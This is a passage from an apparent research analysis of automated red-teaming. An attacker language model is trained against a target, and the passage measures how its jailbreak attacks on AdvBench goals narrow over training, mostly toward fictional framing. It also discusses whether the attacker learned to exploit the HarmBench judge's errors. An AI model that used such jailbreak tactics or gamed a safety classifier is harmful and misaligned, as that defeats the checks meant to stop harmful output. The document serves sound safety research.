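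After every attacker update, the attacker wrote eight attacks on each of 26 other AdvBench goals. Tava calculated the mean embedding distance $d_b$ between the attacks on each goal $b$ and compared the total with that of the untrained attacker:

$$\text{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}.$$

ADR stands for attack diversity retention, and $u$ is the number of attacker updates. In the second run, the mean distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, a ratio of 0.60. The comparison is within goals, so a change in the mix of topics can't affect it.

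Tava counted a run as narrowed only if the ratio and its whole 95% interval were below 0.75. The attacker also had to remain effective, which meant its first attack had to succeed on a share of goals at least ten percentage points higher than before training. Tava measured this success against the untrained target, so changes in the target could not affect it. Other conditions limited invalid attacks and refusals of harmless requests. Tava checked the three runs after 4, 8 and 12 rounds.

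| Rounds | Run | Diversity ratio (95% interval) | Ratio matched for length | Goals where the first attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.08 (0.99–1.18) | 1.29 | 42% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.84 (0.77–0.93) | 0.86 | 4% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.79 (0.71–0.87) | 0.99 | 35% |
| 8 | 1 | 0.67 (0.59–0.754) | 0.76 | 92% |
| 8 | 2 | 0.77 (0.69–0.88) | 0.89 | 38% |
| 8 | 3 | 0.79 (0.70–0.89) | 0.99 | 58% |
| 12 | 1 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.71 | 85% |
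| 12 | 2 | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0.68 | 58% |
| 12 | 3 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.72 | 77% |

All three runs met the criterion after 12 rounds, with a mean ratio of 0.623, but none met it after four or eight. Before falling, diversity rose to 1.41 after the first update in Run 1 and to 1.66 after the second in Run 2, so researchers running a short experiment could have concluded that training makes attacks more varied.

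### How far the result can be trusted

Tava decided to stop partly for budget reasons, but only after seeing that all three intervals were below 0.75 at update 22. The ratio fluctuates, and in Run 1 it had recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates. Stopping when the ratio happens to be low makes the final intervals look more certain than they are. The last checks used newly sampled attacks, but the attackers had trained for only two more updates, and 47% to 74% of the texts had also appeared in the previous sample.

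The overall decline is still convincing, since diversity fell in all three runs. There is less evidence that it would have stayed below 0.75, because the whole interval was below 0.75 at only three or four of the 24 checkpoints in each run. The final ratios were close (0.61 to 0.63), but all three runs used the same 26 goals, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Longer attacks explain part of the drop in diversity. Even before training, long attacks on the same goal had more similar embeddings than short ones, and by the end the attacks in Runs 1 and 3 were about twice as long. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the measured final loss of diversity was about a fifth smaller. The length-matched ratios are still clearly below 1, but all three intervals extend above 0.75. The matching is rough because at least 92% of the later pairs in Runs 1 and 3 fell into the longest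 band, which has no upper limit.

A more serious problem is that the ratio includes failed attacks. The untrained attacker's first attack succeeded on at most one of the 26 goals, so the ratio compares the spread of mostly failed attacks with the spread of much more successful ones. An attacker that only stopped using approaches that don't work would also get a lower ratio.

Tava's data on tactics are useful here because they cover only successful attacks. An encoder matched each success during training to the closest of seven short descriptions of tactics, such as fictional framing or a change of format. In Run 1, the effective number of tactics, calculated from the normalised entropies, was between 2.7 and 4.7 for the first 20 updates and about 2 for the last four, when fictional framing accounted for around 80% of the successes. In Run 3, it stayed between 3.5 and 4.4 throughout. Yet the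 two runs ended with almost the same diversity ratio.

The two measures could both be right. Tava pooled the tactics over 96 goals, so an attacker that had settled on one tactic per goal, but not the same one for every goal, would look varied in the pool and narrow within each goal. The embeddings could also have become more similar because the attacks grew more alike in length and wording while the tactics stayed varied. No person labelled the attacks, so we can't tell which happened in Run 3. Only Run 1 clearly shows an attacker relying on a single tactic.

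### Three explanations for narrowing

An attacker's successes may become less varied because the target has fewer weaknesses left, because the attacker keeps using the same few tactics, or because it has learned to prompt replies that the judge wrongly counts as successes.

Tava's figures give little support to the idea that the target ran out of weaknesses. The success rate against the current target rose during training. Between the first three updates and the last three, total successes rose from 541 to 5,616, and successes with changes of format rose from about 290 to 880. The share of successes that used changes of format fell from 53% to 16% because successes with fiction increased much faster, from about 80 to 3,550. The target was clearly still vulnerable to changes of format, although we can't calculate how often each tactic worked without the number of attempts per tactic.

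Tava's target may have learned too little to push the attacker toward other kinds of attack. Each update used at most 64 successful attacks, and the same attacker continued from round to round. Yun and colleagues trained their target on all the attacks found so far, reset the attacker and pooled the results. These differences could explain why they found that updating the target increases diversity, while diversity fell in Tava's runs. Tava had no comparison run with a fixed target, so the effect of updating it there is unknown. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attackers settled on fiction against a fixed GPT-4.1, so attacks can narrow even when the target doesn't change.

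It is harder to tell whether the attacker exploited the judge, since nobody checked Tava's successes by hand. The HarmBench classifier could have raised few false alarms at the start, when the success rate was about 4%, but the replies were different by the end, so false alarms may have become more common. Two findings give reason to doubt that the move towards fiction exploited the judge's errors. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw the same move when they used GPT-4.1 as the judge during training, and their attacks also succeeded under the HarmBench classifier, which was not used in that training. Eiras and colleagues also found that this classifier was less likely to flag replies written as stories, which would make fiction less rewarding for the attacker. However, they made their stories by rewriting ordinary replies, and an attacker could have found a kind of story that the classifier was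 more likely to flag.

### Tests that separate the explanations

Researchers can test the explanations directly if they keep the final target and the attacks and replies from every round.

| Test | If the target has fewer weaknesses | If the attacker has collapsed | If it exploits the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train fresh attackers on the final target | They find little that is new | They find tactics that the old attacker had dropped | They may find the same flaw in the judge |
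| Replay varied early attacks on the final target | Most now fail | Many still succeed | Depends on how many early successes were real |
| Relabel late successes with people or another judge | Most are confirmed | Most are confirmed | Many are rejected |

Researchers should start several fresh attackers from different random seeds and pool their successful attacks, because a single fresh attacker may collapse too. Tava's three runs ended with quite different mixes of tactics, so the pooled attacks would probably be more varied than those from any one run.

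A fresh attacker can also fail against an unsafe target, because it has nothing to learn from if all its first attacks fail. The novelty method found no successful attacks on Llama-2-7b-chat, while 63% of the attacks from Lee and colleagues' two-stage method succeeded against the same model. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when both models started untrained, the target quickly dominated, so they trained the attacker alone first. Fresh attackers should get a similar head start, and the same number of queries as the old attacker.

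Replaying old attacks takes less work, but the target may have memorised the exact texts it trained on. The replay should therefore use attacks that were kept out of the target's training, and report results for each tactic. Tava's attacks on the 26 test goals are suitable because they were never used to train either model. They remain private, so only Tava can run this test.

People should relabel a sample of early successes as well as late ones, because a judge can be wrong from the start. Checking 100 of each would cost about $370 at the price Souly and colleagues paid. If people confirmed 90% of the early successes but only 60% of the late ones, the attacker would probably have learned to exploit the judge, whereas similar shares would make exploitation an unlikely cause of the narrowing. The sample should include enough successes from each tactic to show whether most of the rejected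 ones use the same tactic.
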